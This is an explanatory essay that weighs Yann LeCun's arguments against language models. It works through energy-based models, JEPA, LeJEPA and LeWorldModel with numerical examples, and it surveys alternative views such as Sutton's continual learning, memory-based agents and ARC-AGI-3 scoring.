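雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, an edited Chinese version of his September 2026 keynote at the European Conference on Computer Vision, gives another example. If a camera films the corner of a room, the next frame depends on whether somebody walks in, and the current frame doesn't contain that information.

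The example also points to a difficulty for LeCun, because the person who walks in may be the most important thing in the video. A gate change on a departure board alters only a few pixels and nobody can predict it, but a robot that ignores it will miss the plane. LeCun suggests using the configurator to prepare the perception module for the task, and adding training signals for things engineers already know are important. This helps less in unfamiliar situations, where engineers may not know what matters. Training does penalise a generative model for getting the gate number wrong, but only slightly, because the number takes up so little of the picture.

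### Whether language models search

In LeCun's design, reasoning is a search for actions that lower the predicted cost. He says language models do nothing like this. They produce each token by passing the text once through a fixed series of layers, and according to 雷峰网, he told the September audience that no reasoning takes place inside the network during that pass. Models compensate by writing far more tokens than the answer needs.

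A language model that writes 200 words about the taxi and 200 about the train has to run its network more than 500 times. LeCun's actor could compare the two options with a few predictions each, without putting anything into words.

One reply is that written reasoning has become a kind of search. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, learned to recheck its steps and try other approaches. A model that does this is exploring options and rejecting bad ones, and its text records what it has tried. Developers can add more search by sampling many answers and checking them with a program.

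LeCun's statement to Gamble that language models "don't have any ability to really search for an answer" is therefore too strong. He softens it in the same interview when he calls written reasoning a very inefficient way to approach the real thing. He may well be right about the inefficiency, but comparing a few hundred tokens with a few predictions doesn't prove it. His planner might have to revise its plan many times, and he calls the slow mode "onerous" in his paper. A fair test would measure how much computation each system needs to reach the same success rate on the same problems.

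A deeper difference is how each system evaluates possible answers. LeCun's actor minimises an explicit cost. A language model relies on strategies it learned largely from problems with checkable answers, so it may search less well when answers can't be checked. But LeCun's cost function also has to be designed or learned, and scoring how enjoyable a week in Paris would be is much harder than scoring a missed flight.

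LeCun also told Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. In an April 2026 lecture, he said that acting without such predictions might be dangerous, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). If "completely incapable" is meant literally, it is hard to explain how GPT-6 Astra did so well in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3. He could still be right about kitchens and factories, where the effects of actions are harder to predict.

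### His other arguments

LeCun has several further objections to the current approach:

- People learn much of their common sense from the physical world and never write it down, so it is missing from text.
- By the age of four, a child has taken in about as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text.
- Small errors may build up as an autoregressive model continues from its own output.
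- Reinforcement learning needs too many trials, because a single reward carries little information.
- Imitating experts takes a huge amount of data for each task, and even billions of hours of driving records haven't produced a car that can drive itself everywhere.
- A system that uses knowledge and skills it already has isn't showing intelligence, which LeCun defines as the ability to solve new problems.

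### What has changed since 2022

LeCun's core position has hardly changed. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) listed world models, memory, reasoning and hierarchical planning among the things AI lacked. The slides already used the phrase "Advanced Machine Intelligence", which later became the name of his company. His example of a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours appears in the 2022 paper, in those slides and in the September 2026 keynote.

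LeCun's tone has become much sharper. In 2022 he wrote that he did not believe scaling was enough. By April 2026 he was calling the industry's bet on language models reaching human-level intelligence "complete BS", Brown University reported. In September he advised an audience of vision researchers to give up both generative models and language models. He described Dario Amodei as "completely deluded" in an interview at the start of October, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

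At the same time, he has conceded more about what language models can do. In 2022 he thought they were capable of only very limited reasoning, but he now makes an exception for code and mathematics, because they involve manipulating symbols. He also said in 2022 that giving a language model a goal at run time was essentially impossible. Anyone who asks a coding agent to fix a bug now does roughly that, although LeCun would probably say that a real goal is a cost function the system minimises, not a sentence in its input.

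This exception lets him answer the mathematical results of 2026. In the September keynote, he acknowledged that AI could win mathematical olympiads, but said that training on text alone would never lead to human-level intelligence, however high the scores in mathematics and coding. Two months later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof has 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. LeCun doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the proof.

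Given LeCun's view of mathematics, the proof needn't change his mind about robots. But it is no longer defensible to call these models' reasoning "very limited". The proof is also hard to reconcile with his definition of intelligence, because even allowing for Alpöge's part in the work, a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years was certainly new.

LeCun is also cautious about his own approach. He said at Brown that within five years, "at the very best", researchers might be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

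### AMI Labs

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after 12 years. He founded AMI Labs in Paris the following month and is its executive chairman. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, also runs Nabla, which makes software for doctors and is AMI's first announced partner. In March 2026 AMI raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion from investors including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos's investment firm.

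AMI wants to build general-purpose world models for running physical systems. LeCun's examples in Gamble include a jet engine, a chemical process and treatment to control a patient's blood sugar. Such tasks suit his design because sensors produce continuous, noisy data and engineers can measure what each action does. But the tasks are much narrower than general intelligence, so AMI could succeed as a business without showing that LeCun is right about the route to human-level AI. He says the language-model companies can likewise succeed without showing that their own approach leads there.

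AMI has put nothing on sale and doesn't appear to have demonstrated the full 2022 design. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, said that the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reports that even the suppliers and partners of world-model companies sometimes don't know exactly what the companies are working on, apparently because the companies fear being copied. The public evidence for LeCun's approach comes mainly from separate JEPA models, several of which he and his colleagues built at Meta.

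## How energy-based and joint-embedding models work

An energy function takes a question x and a possible answer y and returns a number, E(x, y), which is low if the two fit together and high if they don't. In LeCun's robot, the energy measures how bad a state is, but the idea also works for other kinds of questions. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) gives the example of a snowy road and slow driving, a pair that should have low energy.

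To answer a question, an energy-based model keeps x fixed and searches for the y with the lowest energy:

ŷ = argmin E(x, y), taken over all possible y

If there are only a few possible answers, the model can try them all. If y is continuous, it can use gradient descent. Suppose x is the square of y, and the model has learned the energy function E = (y² − x)². Given x = 9 and a first guess of 2, gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 moves the guess to 2.4, then 2.71, then 2.89, and on towards 3. From a first guess of −2, it reaches −3, which is also correct. An ordinary network that outputs one number and minimises squared error would answer 0, the average of 3 and −3, if both were equally common in its training data. That answer has an energy of 81. The same kind of averaging produces LeCun's half-transparent pens.

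The search can also fail. From a first guess of exactly 0 it never moves, because the slope there is zero.

As in LeCun's planner, the search does not change the network's parameters. Training them requires a separate formula, the loss, which measures how good the energy function is.

### From energies to probabilities

A standard formula turns energies into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(−E(x, y′)) over every possible answer y′

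Z, the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a car has to choose between three speeds on a snowy road:

| Speed | Energy | exp(−E) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0 | 1.000 | 70.5% |
| 50 km/h | 1 | 0.368 | 25.9% |
| 80 km/h | 3 | 0.050 | 3.5% |

Here Z is 1.000 + 0.368 + 0.050 = 1.418. But for a 100-by-100 grid of pixels that are each black or white, Z has about 10³⁰¹⁰ terms. A computer adding a billion billion terms every second since the Big Bang would have added fewer than 10³⁶ of them by now.

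Language models compute probabilities one token at a time, so normalizing them for a ten-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes ten sums of 100,000 terms each, instead of one sum of 10⁵⁰ terms. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) counts these autoregressive models as energy-based too, because the negative logarithm of an answer's probability is an energy. In this broad sense, both sides of the dispute use energy functions, but they disagree about whether a model should search for a low-energy answer when it responds.

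LeCun's solution is to do without Z. The car only has to find the speed with the lowest energy, so the exact probabilities of the others don't matter. Dawid and LeCun acknowledge that this makes it harder to tell how certain the model is, and that engineers can't directly compare the outputs of separately trained models, because energies have no fixed units.

The units also matter when engineers add energy functions together to combine requirements, which is one of the main attractions of these functions. Suppose the driver is in a hurry, and another model gives the three speeds energies of 3, 1 and 0 for arriving late. The totals are 3, 2 and 3, so the car chooses 50 km/h, a sensible compromise. If the lateness model used a scale that made its energies three times as large, the totals would be 9, 4 and 3, and the car would drive at 80 km/h through the snow. Dai and Du warn that such combinations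 work only if the parts are accurate and on suitable scales.

### Two ways to train an energy function

If training only lowered the energy of correct answers, a network could give every answer an energy of zero, and the search couldn't use energy to find the correct one. Researchers have two main ways to prevent this.

Contrastive methods lower the energy of correct answers and raise the energy of wrong ones. One common loss is

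loss = max(0, E(x, y) − E(x, y′) + m)

where y is a correct answer, y′ is a wrong one, and m is the gap that training should create between them. If the correct answer has energy 1, the wrong one 1.5, and m is 2, the loss is 1.5. Training pushes the two energies apart until they differ by 2. The wrong answers can be damaged copies of real data, mismatched pairs such as photographs of two different objects, or answers to which the model mistakenly gives a low energy.

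Dawid and LeCun show that maximum likelihood, the usual way of training a probabilistic model, is also contrastive. If 30 km/h is the correct speed in the example above, a training step pushes its energy down with a strength of 0.295 and pushes the energies of the other two speeds up with strengths of 0.259 and 0.035. The wrong answer with the lowest energy gets the strongest upward push. Pretraining a language model works the same way, with every token in the vocabulary except the correct one serving as a wrong answer.

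Images have far too many possible wrong answers to list, so training has to rely on samples of them. Dividing each of n dimensions into ten parts gives 10ⁿ regions, and the energy may be wrongly low in any region that no sample has reached. LeCun therefore prefers regularised methods, which limit how much of the space can have low energy, so that lowering the energy around real data forces it to rise elsewhere.

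A simple regularised model stores 100 typical images and defines the energy of any image as its squared distance from the nearest one. Only 100 points can have zero energy, so training has to put them where the data are. Latent variables need a similar limit. A variable that records only whether the pen falls left or right is harmless, but one with unlimited capacity could encode the entire answer, which would give every answer zero energy.

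LeCun's argument is plausible but not conclusive, because training doesn't have to cover the whole space of wrong answers if it concentrates on likely mistakes. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) compared regularised and contrastive methods on artificial data generated from known hidden variables. With 2,048 variables, two regularised methods recovered more than 99.9% of the variation, against 73% for a contrastive method called InfoNCE. However, the researchers attribute the gap to keeping one of InfoNCE's settings fixed at every size, so a better-tuned version might do well.

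### How a JEPA works

A JEPA is an energy-based model that compares representations instead of raw data. Given a video of a pen that someone has just let go, it works like this:

1. An encoder turns x, the frames so far, into a representation s(x).
2. An encoder turns y, the frames that follow, into a representation s(y).
3. A predictor takes s(x) and produces a guess at s(y). It may also receive an action or a latent variable.
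4. The energy is the squared distance between the guess and s(y).

If s(y) is (1.0, 0.2) and the guess is (0.8, 0.1), the energy is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. Real representations usually have hundreds of numbers.

A JEPA can ignore unpredictable details because it encodes y as well as x. In slides for a summer school, LeCun (2022) noted that versions of y with the same representation also have the same energy, so a pen that falls left and one that falls right can both count as correct.

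A trained JEPA produces representations rather than pictures or text. To use these, engineers often freeze the encoder and train a probe, a small formula that extracts a fact, such as an object's name, from the representation. They can also use the predictor for planning.

The design's main problem is representation collapse, which can happen because the encoder is free to discard information. If the encoder turns every video into (0, 0) and the predictor always outputs (0, 0), the prediction error is zero but the representation is useless. A generative model can't reach zero error this way because it has to predict the actual pixels, which it can't change.

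Collapse can also be partial. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) describes cases in which the representations differ but occupy only a few of the available dimensions. For example, a representation might have 192 numbers, each a fixed multiple of the first.

### How researchers prevent collapse

For years the most common solution was to use a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Gradient descent trains the encoder for x, while the encoder for y is a running average of the x encoder's past versions. After each step, the y encoder's parameters might become 99% of their old values plus 1% of the x encoder's new ones. Training can't directly change the target to make it easier to predict, so the two encoders are less likely to drift towards the same constant output. Meta's video model V-JEPA 2 uses this method.

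The method often works, but a constant representation would still give a perfect score, and researchers don't fully understand why training usually avoids it. Balestriero and LeCun compare the search for safeguards to "a game of Whac-A-Mole". They cite earlier research on image models which found that removing the slow copy and the predictor without adding anything else makes the encoders collapse, and probes then do no better than chance.

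Another method, VICReg, computes two penalties over each batch of training examples. One applies if any number in the representation varies too little from one example to the next, and the other if any two numbers are correlated. These penalties discourage the model from giving every example the same representation, but they don't rule out every kind of redundancy. Suppose the first number in a representation follows a bell curve, and a coin toss decides whether the second is equal to it or its negative. Each number varies enough and the two are uncorrelated, so both penalties are zero, even though the second number adds only a plus or minus sign. VICReg includes an extra network to reduce such dependencies, but it isn't guaranteed to do so.

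LeJEPA is stricter and requires the representations to form an isotropic Gaussian, a cloud of points with a bell-curve shape and the same spread in every direction. Such a cloud can't be a single point, a line or an X.

Balestriero and LeCun also argue that this shape is best when nobody knows what the representation will be used for. Suppose a representation has two numbers, and someone later trains a probe that gives each a weight and adds them up. The uncertainty in the weights is proportional to 1/v₁ + 1/v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the two numbers. This sum is 2 if both variances are 1, but 10.5 if they are 1.9 and 0.1, even though the total variance is the same. The probe then needs about five times as much data to be equally reliable. For probes that average over nearby examples, Balestriero and LeCun prove that the Gaussian minimises a standard measure of error for a given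 total variance. A representation designed for one known task might do better with another shape.

Checking the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions would be expensive. LeJEPA's regulariser, SIGReg, instead picks random directions and looks at the cloud along each one, like a series of shadows. This turns every representation into a single number u. SIGReg then measures how far the distribution of these numbers is from a standard bell curve:

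T = n ∫ |φ(t) − exp(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt

Here n is the number of examples, φ(t) is the average of exp(itu) over them, exp(−t²/2) is the value φ(t) would have for a perfect bell curve, and w(t) is a weight that shrinks for large t. If every representation is zero, φ(t) is 1 everywhere, while exp(−t²/2) drops to 0.61 at t = 1 and 0.14 at t = 2, so the penalty is large. The X also fails, because along its diagonal half of the points land exactly on zero.

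A distribution whose projection onto every direction is a standard bell curve must be an isotropic Gaussian, by a classical theorem. SIGReg can't check every direction, but it checks new ones at each training step. Balestriero and LeCun found that 16 new directions per step worked better than thousands of fixed ones.

The full loss is the sum of the prediction error and SIGReg, weighted by a single setting, λ. For still images, LeJEPA doesn't need a predictor. It trains the encoder to give similar representations to several crops of the same photograph.

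This makes training much simpler, and the method worked with about 50 different networks from eight families. On ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, a probe on a large LeJEPA model was right 79% of the time. It is less clear whether LeJEPA is more accurate than older methods. Across eight other image datasets, a LeJEPA model averaged 79.5%, compared with 78.5% for an older JEPA that was twice as large and trained for three times as many passes through the data. But an improved version of the older model reached 80.7%.

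### LeWorldModel

A world model also has to predict the results of actions. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) applies LeJEPA's method to this problem. The model is tiny by current standards, with about 15 million parameters (5 million in the encoder and 10 million in the predictor), and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours.

The training data are recordings of an agent's camera images and actions, without any rewards or descriptions of the task. The encoder reduces each image from about 150,000 numbers to 192. The predictor takes this representation zₜ and the action aₜ, and guesses the next representation. The loss has just two terms:

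L = ‖pred(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

The first term is the prediction error, and the second prevents collapse by making Z, the set of representations in the batch, resemble a Gaussian. The team set λ to 0.1.

To give the trained model a task, someone shows it a picture of the goal. In Push-T, for instance, the agent has to push a T-shaped block into a particular position. The system makes a plan as follows:

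1. The encoder turns the current image and the goal image into representations.
2. The planner generates 300 random sequences of 25 actions each.
3. For each sequence, the predictor works out the final representation in five jumps of five actions.
4. The planner ranks the sequences by the squared distance between the final representation and the goal's.
5. It keeps the best 30, generates 300 new sequences that resemble them, and repeats the process up to 30 times.
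6. The agent carries out the resulting plan, looks at the new image and plans again.

One plan for Push-T can therefore take 300 × 30 × 5 = 45,000 predictions. Each takes little compute, and the whole search finishes in under a second, so simulating thousands of possible futures can be practical when the representation is small. By a rough count, the search takes about as much arithmetic as a language model that uses a trillion parameters per token needs to produce one token. The comparison doesn't show that searching among representations is a more efficient way to reason, because the language model can do vastly more.

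LeCun's 2022 design proposed using gradient descent to improve the actions, though he warned that this might be difficult. It did prove difficult on Push-T, where three forms of gradient descent succeeded 26%, 67% and 84% of the time, compared with 96% for the random search.

### How well it performs

Maes and colleagues tested the model on four simulated tasks. They compared it with two other JEPA-style world models (PLDM and DINO-WM), one system that imitates recorded actions, and two that use reinforcement learning on recorded data. PLDM also learns everything from scratch but needs a seven-term loss. DINO-WM avoids collapse by using a frozen image encoder, DINOv2, that had already been trained on about 142 million images.

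On Push-T, LeWorldModel succeeded in 96% of the 50 test cases, compared with 92% for DINO-WM and 78% for PLDM. Its lead over PLDM is substantial, but it beat DINO-WM by only two cases, too few to be sure it is better. Its clearer advantage over DINO-WM is speed, since it plans up to 48 times faster.

The tests also drew their starting points and goals from the same collection of recordings as the training data. Achituve, Dikstein and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models*, removed this possible overlap when they retrained LeWorldModel at the chip designer Arm. They used 200 separate test cases and got slightly lower scores on Push-T:

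| Task | What the agent does | Original result against the other world models | Success in the Arm retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | Steers a dot through a door to a place in the next room | Behind PLDM and DINO-WM | 88% |
| Reacher | Bends a two-jointed arm into a target pose | Ahead of both | 84% |
| Push-T | Pushes a T-shaped block into position | Ahead of both | 93% |
| OGBench-Cube | Moves a cube with a robot arm | Slightly behind DINO-WM | 69% |

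Surprisingly, the model loses on Two-Room, the simplest task. Maes and colleagues suggest that SIGReg is the cause, because it pushes the data to spread over 192 dimensions when the dot's position has only two. The Arm results support this explanation. With 32 numbers in the representation, success on Two-Room rose to 95%, while a version with a larger encoder and 384 numbers reached only 83%. When the Arm team let the model learn how many of its numbers to use for planning, it used an average of eight and success reached 100%.

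The cube task is harder because its scene is three-dimensional and more detailed, so DINO-WM probably benefits from what its encoder learned from other data. LeWorldModel's representation records the cube's position accurately but contains little information about which way it is turned.

One experiment tests LeCun's central claim, that predicting every detail is wasteful. Maes and colleagues added a third term to the loss, which required the representation to contain enough information to redraw the image. The success rate on the Push-T task fell from 96% to 86%. They suggest the extra term made the encoder use capacity on visual details the planner didn't need. This is good evidence for LeCun's view, but it comes from a very small model on one task with plain graphics. A larger network might have room for both the visual details and the information the planner needs.

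LeWorldModel is still far from LeCun's full design. It has no latent variable for uncertain outcomes, no critic and no hierarchy of plans, and it needs recordings in which every action is labelled. Each goal it plans toward is a state that the recorded agent reached soon after the starting point, 25 time steps later in most tasks. The team calls long-range planning an unsolved problem.

### What the LeJEPA theorem proves

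LeWorldModel's planner assumes that states with similar representations are similar in reality. Klindt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, LeJEPA's training makes this true. They checked their proofs by computer in the Lean language, except for some standard lemmas taken from earlier work.

Suppose N hidden variables describe the world, such as the angles of a robot's joints. Some unknown process turns them into images, and LeJEPA sees only pairs of images from nearby moments. The theorem assumes that each variable follows a bell curve, is independent of the others, and changes between the two images according to

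z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where z and z′ are the old and new values, η is random noise that also follows a bell curve, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how strongly the new value resembles the old one. If the representation has exactly N numbers and is perfectly Gaussian, the smallest possible difference between the representations of the two images is 2(1 − ρ)N on average. The representation reaches this minimum only if it equals the true variables up to a rotation or reflection.

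The proof shows that any distortion makes the model's representations of the two images less similar. If ρ is 0.9, a faithful copy of a variable has a correlation of 0.9 between the images. For a purely quadratic distortion the correlation is 0.9² = 0.81, and for a cubic one it is 0.73. Training makes the two representations as similar as possible, so it favors the undistorted copy.

A rotation mixes the variables together, so no single number in the representation has to correspond to a particular joint, but it preserves all distances. A planner that minimises the distance to a goal will therefore choose the same actions as one that knows the true variables, provided it also knows how actions change them. This result doesn't apply directly to a cost that depends on one particular variable, such as the charge left in a battery, because a rotation changes that cost. Engineers would first have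 to use labelled examples to find the direction in the representation that corresponds to the battery's charge.

The paper also shows that the error stays small if the conditions hold only approximately during training. It further shows that, among worlds with independent variables and the same general kind of random change, the bell curve is the only distribution for which the guarantee holds.

That last result is a problem for real data, as an experiment with the Reacher arm illustrates. When Klindt and colleagues generated the arm's poses at random from a bell curve, a linear formula could explain up to 95% of the link between the representation and the two joint angles. When they used recordings of the arm carrying out its task, the overall figure never exceeded 50%. Only the choice of poses had changed. Yet LeWorldModel plans fairly well on Reacher after training on such recordings,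 so the theorem can't fully explain its success, and planning can evidently work without perfect recovery.

Real video breaks the assumptions in more ways. In a film of someone cooking, the hand and the knife move together, so their positions aren't independent. The knob on the cooker returns to its starting point after a full turn, so its angle can't follow a bell curve. The contents of a closed drawer leave no trace in the image, so no encoder can recover them. The number of relevant variables is unknown and changes during the film, for example when someone opens a cupboard.

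A representation of the wrong size can work less well even for a simple system. The Arm team simulated a system with four hidden variables, and LeWorldModel recovered 98% of the variables' variation with a representation of four numbers but only 90% with eight.

The theorem also describes only the best possible solution, not how much data a network needs to find it or whether gradient descent will get there. It doesn't cover a predictor that has to learn the effects of actions, which is the part a robot needs most. Klindt and colleagues found that adding a predictor made little difference in a small test without actions, but they haven't proved this in general.

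There is some evidence that the method is useful even where the theorem doesn't apply. On a set of photographs labelled with nine visual factors, probes on a LeJEPA encoder averaged 68% accuracy. An encoder trained on the same images with an older method, DINO, scored 59%, and DINOv2 scored 66% after training on far more images. But success at labelling still photographs doesn't show that a model can predict what happens next.

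Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data from agents that explore almost at random, since this comes closest to meeting the theorem's conditions. This is practical for a robot arm in a laboratory, but much harder to reconcile with LeCun's hope of learning from ordinary video, in which people mostly act on purpose.

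## Other views of what is missing

Many researchers doubt that current methods are enough, but don't think LeCun's architecture is the solution. Richard Sutton wants systems that never stop learning, François Chollet wants ones that learn from very little data, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants neural networks combined with explicit symbols and rules. Demis Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever expect deep learning to reach general intelligence with a few more ideas.

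### Learning that never stops

Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. Supporters of scaling often quote his "bitter lesson", but he doubts that language models are a good example of it, because they get so much of their knowledge from people. In July 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab in Toronto. They want to build agents that learn from their own experience instead of from large data sets, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*.

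Sutton dislikes the term "continual learning" because "all learning is continual," as he says in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. People keep learning throughout their lives, but a language model's parameters stay fixed once it is in use, so nothing it works out for a customer changes them.

Sutton and Javed base their argument on the big world hypothesis, which is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's knowledge is therefore always an approximation and needs constant updating. Suppose a road takes 10 minutes to drive for half the year and 20 minutes during roadworks. The best fixed estimate is 15 minutes, which is wrong by 5 minutes all year. An agent that keeps learning can move its estimate to 20 soon after the roadworks begin. Sutton and Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake", which fits the hypothesis because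 any program that generates such data is simpler than the world.

Sutton estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. In June 2026 he argued that generative AI is good at imitation but can't evaluate its own output, so it is incapable of real discovery, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. That conclusion looks too strong given the year's new mathematical proofs by AI, although a separate proof checker evaluated many of them.

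### Forgetting old skills and losing the ability to learn new ones

The obvious solution is to keep training the model while people use it. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones.

A network with two parameters is enough to show the problem. Suppose it predicts a train's delay by adding one number if it is raining and another if it is rush hour. It first trains on wet rush hours, when trains are 10 minutes late, and gradient descent sets both numbers to 5. It then trains only on wet days outside rush hour, when trains are on time. The number for rain falls to 0, while the number for rush hour stays at 5. The network now predicts a 5-minute delay for a wet rush hour, where it used to correctly predict 10. It could have fit all the data with 0 for rain and 10 for rush hour, but the second round of training included no rush hours,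 so it never changed the number for rush hour.

Engineers usually prevent forgetting by mixing old examples with the new ones. This works well, but they have to store the old data and keep processing it.

Another obstacle is loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes worse at learning anything new. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about as good as a simple linear model, even though the tasks had not become harder. A longer version of the study, published in *Nature* in 2024, found the same decline in a simulated walking robot when the friction of the floor kept changing.

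A new network starts with small random parameters, so its units (the simple elements that make up each layer) respond to many different things. Long training reduces this variety. Some units end up outputting zero for every input, and gradient descent can't change this because small changes to their parameters have no effect on the network's output.

The researchers' solution, continual backpropagation, adds one step to ordinary training. It keeps a running score of how useful each unit is:

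u ← 0.99 u + 0.01 |h| Σ |w|

Here h is the unit's current output, and the sum adds the absolute values of the parameters w that carry this output to the next layer. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing parameters of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The score of a unit that always outputs zero shrinks by 1% at every step.

Occasionally, the algorithm resets the unit with the lowest score, giving it new random incoming parameters. It sets the outgoing parameters to zero so that the reset doesn't suddenly change the network's answers. New units get a grace period because they would otherwise be reset next. At a rate of one in 10,000 units per step, a layer of 100 units has one reset every 100 steps. With this change, accuracy on the photograph tasks no longer declined.

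Sutton says in the podcast that the ideas behind this algorithm make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The photograph experiment doesn't show that, because it never retested the network on earlier tasks. Resetting units could even make forgetting worse. A unit that matters only for an earlier task is inactive during the current one, so its score drops and the algorithm may reset it. The experiments also used networks far smaller than today's language models. They are good evidence that ordinary training can make a network lose its ability to learn, but they don't show that anyone has solved continual learning.

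### Oak Lab's plan

Sutton's broader design, OaK, is a reinforcement-learning agent with a world model. According to *The OaK Architecture* (2025), an abstract from the Canadian AI institute Amii, every part of the agent learns continually, and the agent also learns a separate step size for each parameter. A robot could use large steps for parameters that track how slippery the floor is today and tiny ones for those that describe its own arms. This seems a more promising way to prevent forgetting than resets alone, because parameters with small steps keep what they have learned for longer.

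The agent also invents its own abstractions, in five steps:

1. It constructs a feature, such as "the door is open".
2. It sets itself the task of making the feature true.
3. It learns an option, which is a way of acting together with a rule for when to stop.
4. It learns to predict what the option leads to, for instance that opening the door takes ten seconds and gives access to the corridor.
5. It plans with these predictions, treating "open the door" as a single action.

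LeCun left open how his robot would learn to divide a trip into subgoals, and Sutton's OaK is an attempt to answer that question. Both men think AI needs world models and planning, but they disagree about reward. Sutton considers it central, while LeCun thinks it carries too little information to learn much from.

Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. A single modern data-centre processor can use about 50 times as much. Oak Lab doesn't appear to have demonstrated anything close to this. Sutton told The Decoder that current deep learning is "weak and inefficient" and needs fundamentally new ideas, which suggests the work will take a long time. Investors are willing to wait, including Sequoia Capital, the host of the podcast (Nichols, 2026, *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment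 from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital*).

### Can memory replace learning?

A common reply to Sutton is that a model can learn without changing its parameters. It can keep recent experience in its context window and write longer-lasting notes to files, while its developers retrain it every few months.

Several results from 2026 support this reply. Simon Frieder built an agent for ARC-AGI-3, the set of games with unexplained rules, using an open language model. The agent tests its guesses about a game a few actions at a time and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files. Frieder (2026) reports in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* that it scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, although nobody had trained its parameters on the test games.

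Better memory can also improve results without any change to the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment with GPT-5.6 in which one setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning and the other turned on compaction, which condenses the older parts of a long conversation to save space. In one game with six levels, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with both settings on.

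The same evidence shows that performance can depend heavily on what a model keeps in memory. GPT-6 Astra lost more than a third of its score when it had to choose for itself which notes to carry forward. People can learn from an experience without having decided in advance to remember it.

Most of these games also take people only a few minutes, while a job lasts much longer. Suppose an agent reads and writes 50,000 tokens an hour. It fills a million-token context window in 20 hours. In a working year of 2,000 hours it processes 100 million tokens, and the window can hold only 1% of them. The agent can search its notes for a fact, such as a customer's address, but notes are a poor way to store a skill that is hard to describe, such as the taste in video clips that Patel's editors spend months acquiring.

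Changing the parameters has worked well too. In the 2024 ARC Prize competition, which used static puzzles, the breakthrough was test-time training, in which a program briefly trains the network on each new puzzle's examples before answering. This raised the best score to 53.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). One of Frieder's submissions combined both approaches. It used notes during the games, and he had improved its parameters beforehand with reinforcement learning on recordings of his agents.

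Developers already retrain their models often. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of official scores, includes two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, dated 10 September and 17 October 2026. The newer one scored 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, up from 3.26%. OpenAI released GPT-6 at the start of September and GPT-6.2 in mid-November. So new knowledge can reach a model's parameters within weeks, but the developer selects it, and every customer gets the same knowledge. A law firm that wants the model to learn the firm's habits has to train a separate copy, and then forgetting becomes a problem again.

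Memory therefore seems to be a good substitute for continual learning over hours, but its value over months is still unclear. Researchers could settle this by giving two copies of a model the same job for half a year and comparing how much they improve. Both would keep notes, but only one would also update its parameters.

### Measuring how fast a system learns

Chollet cares more about how much experience learning takes than about whether it continues. ARC-AGI-3, which his foundation launched in March 2026, measures this with games that are new to both people and models.

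The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. It can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody explains what these actions do or how to win. It has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and make a plan. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, so knowledge from the internet should be of little use. The designers also rejected any level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

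Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed it. Its statement that humans can solve every game is therefore true of people as a group, but a typical person would fail some of the games.

The score for a level depends on the number of actions:

S = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the AI took, and h is the median for people who finished the level. If people need 10 actions, an AI that also needs 10 scores 100%, one that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 50 scores 4%. After 50 the test stops the attempt. An AI that beats people can earn up to 115% on a level, which offsets weaker levels, though the total for a game can't exceed 100%. (The paper's printed formula squares the cap as well, which would allow 132%.)

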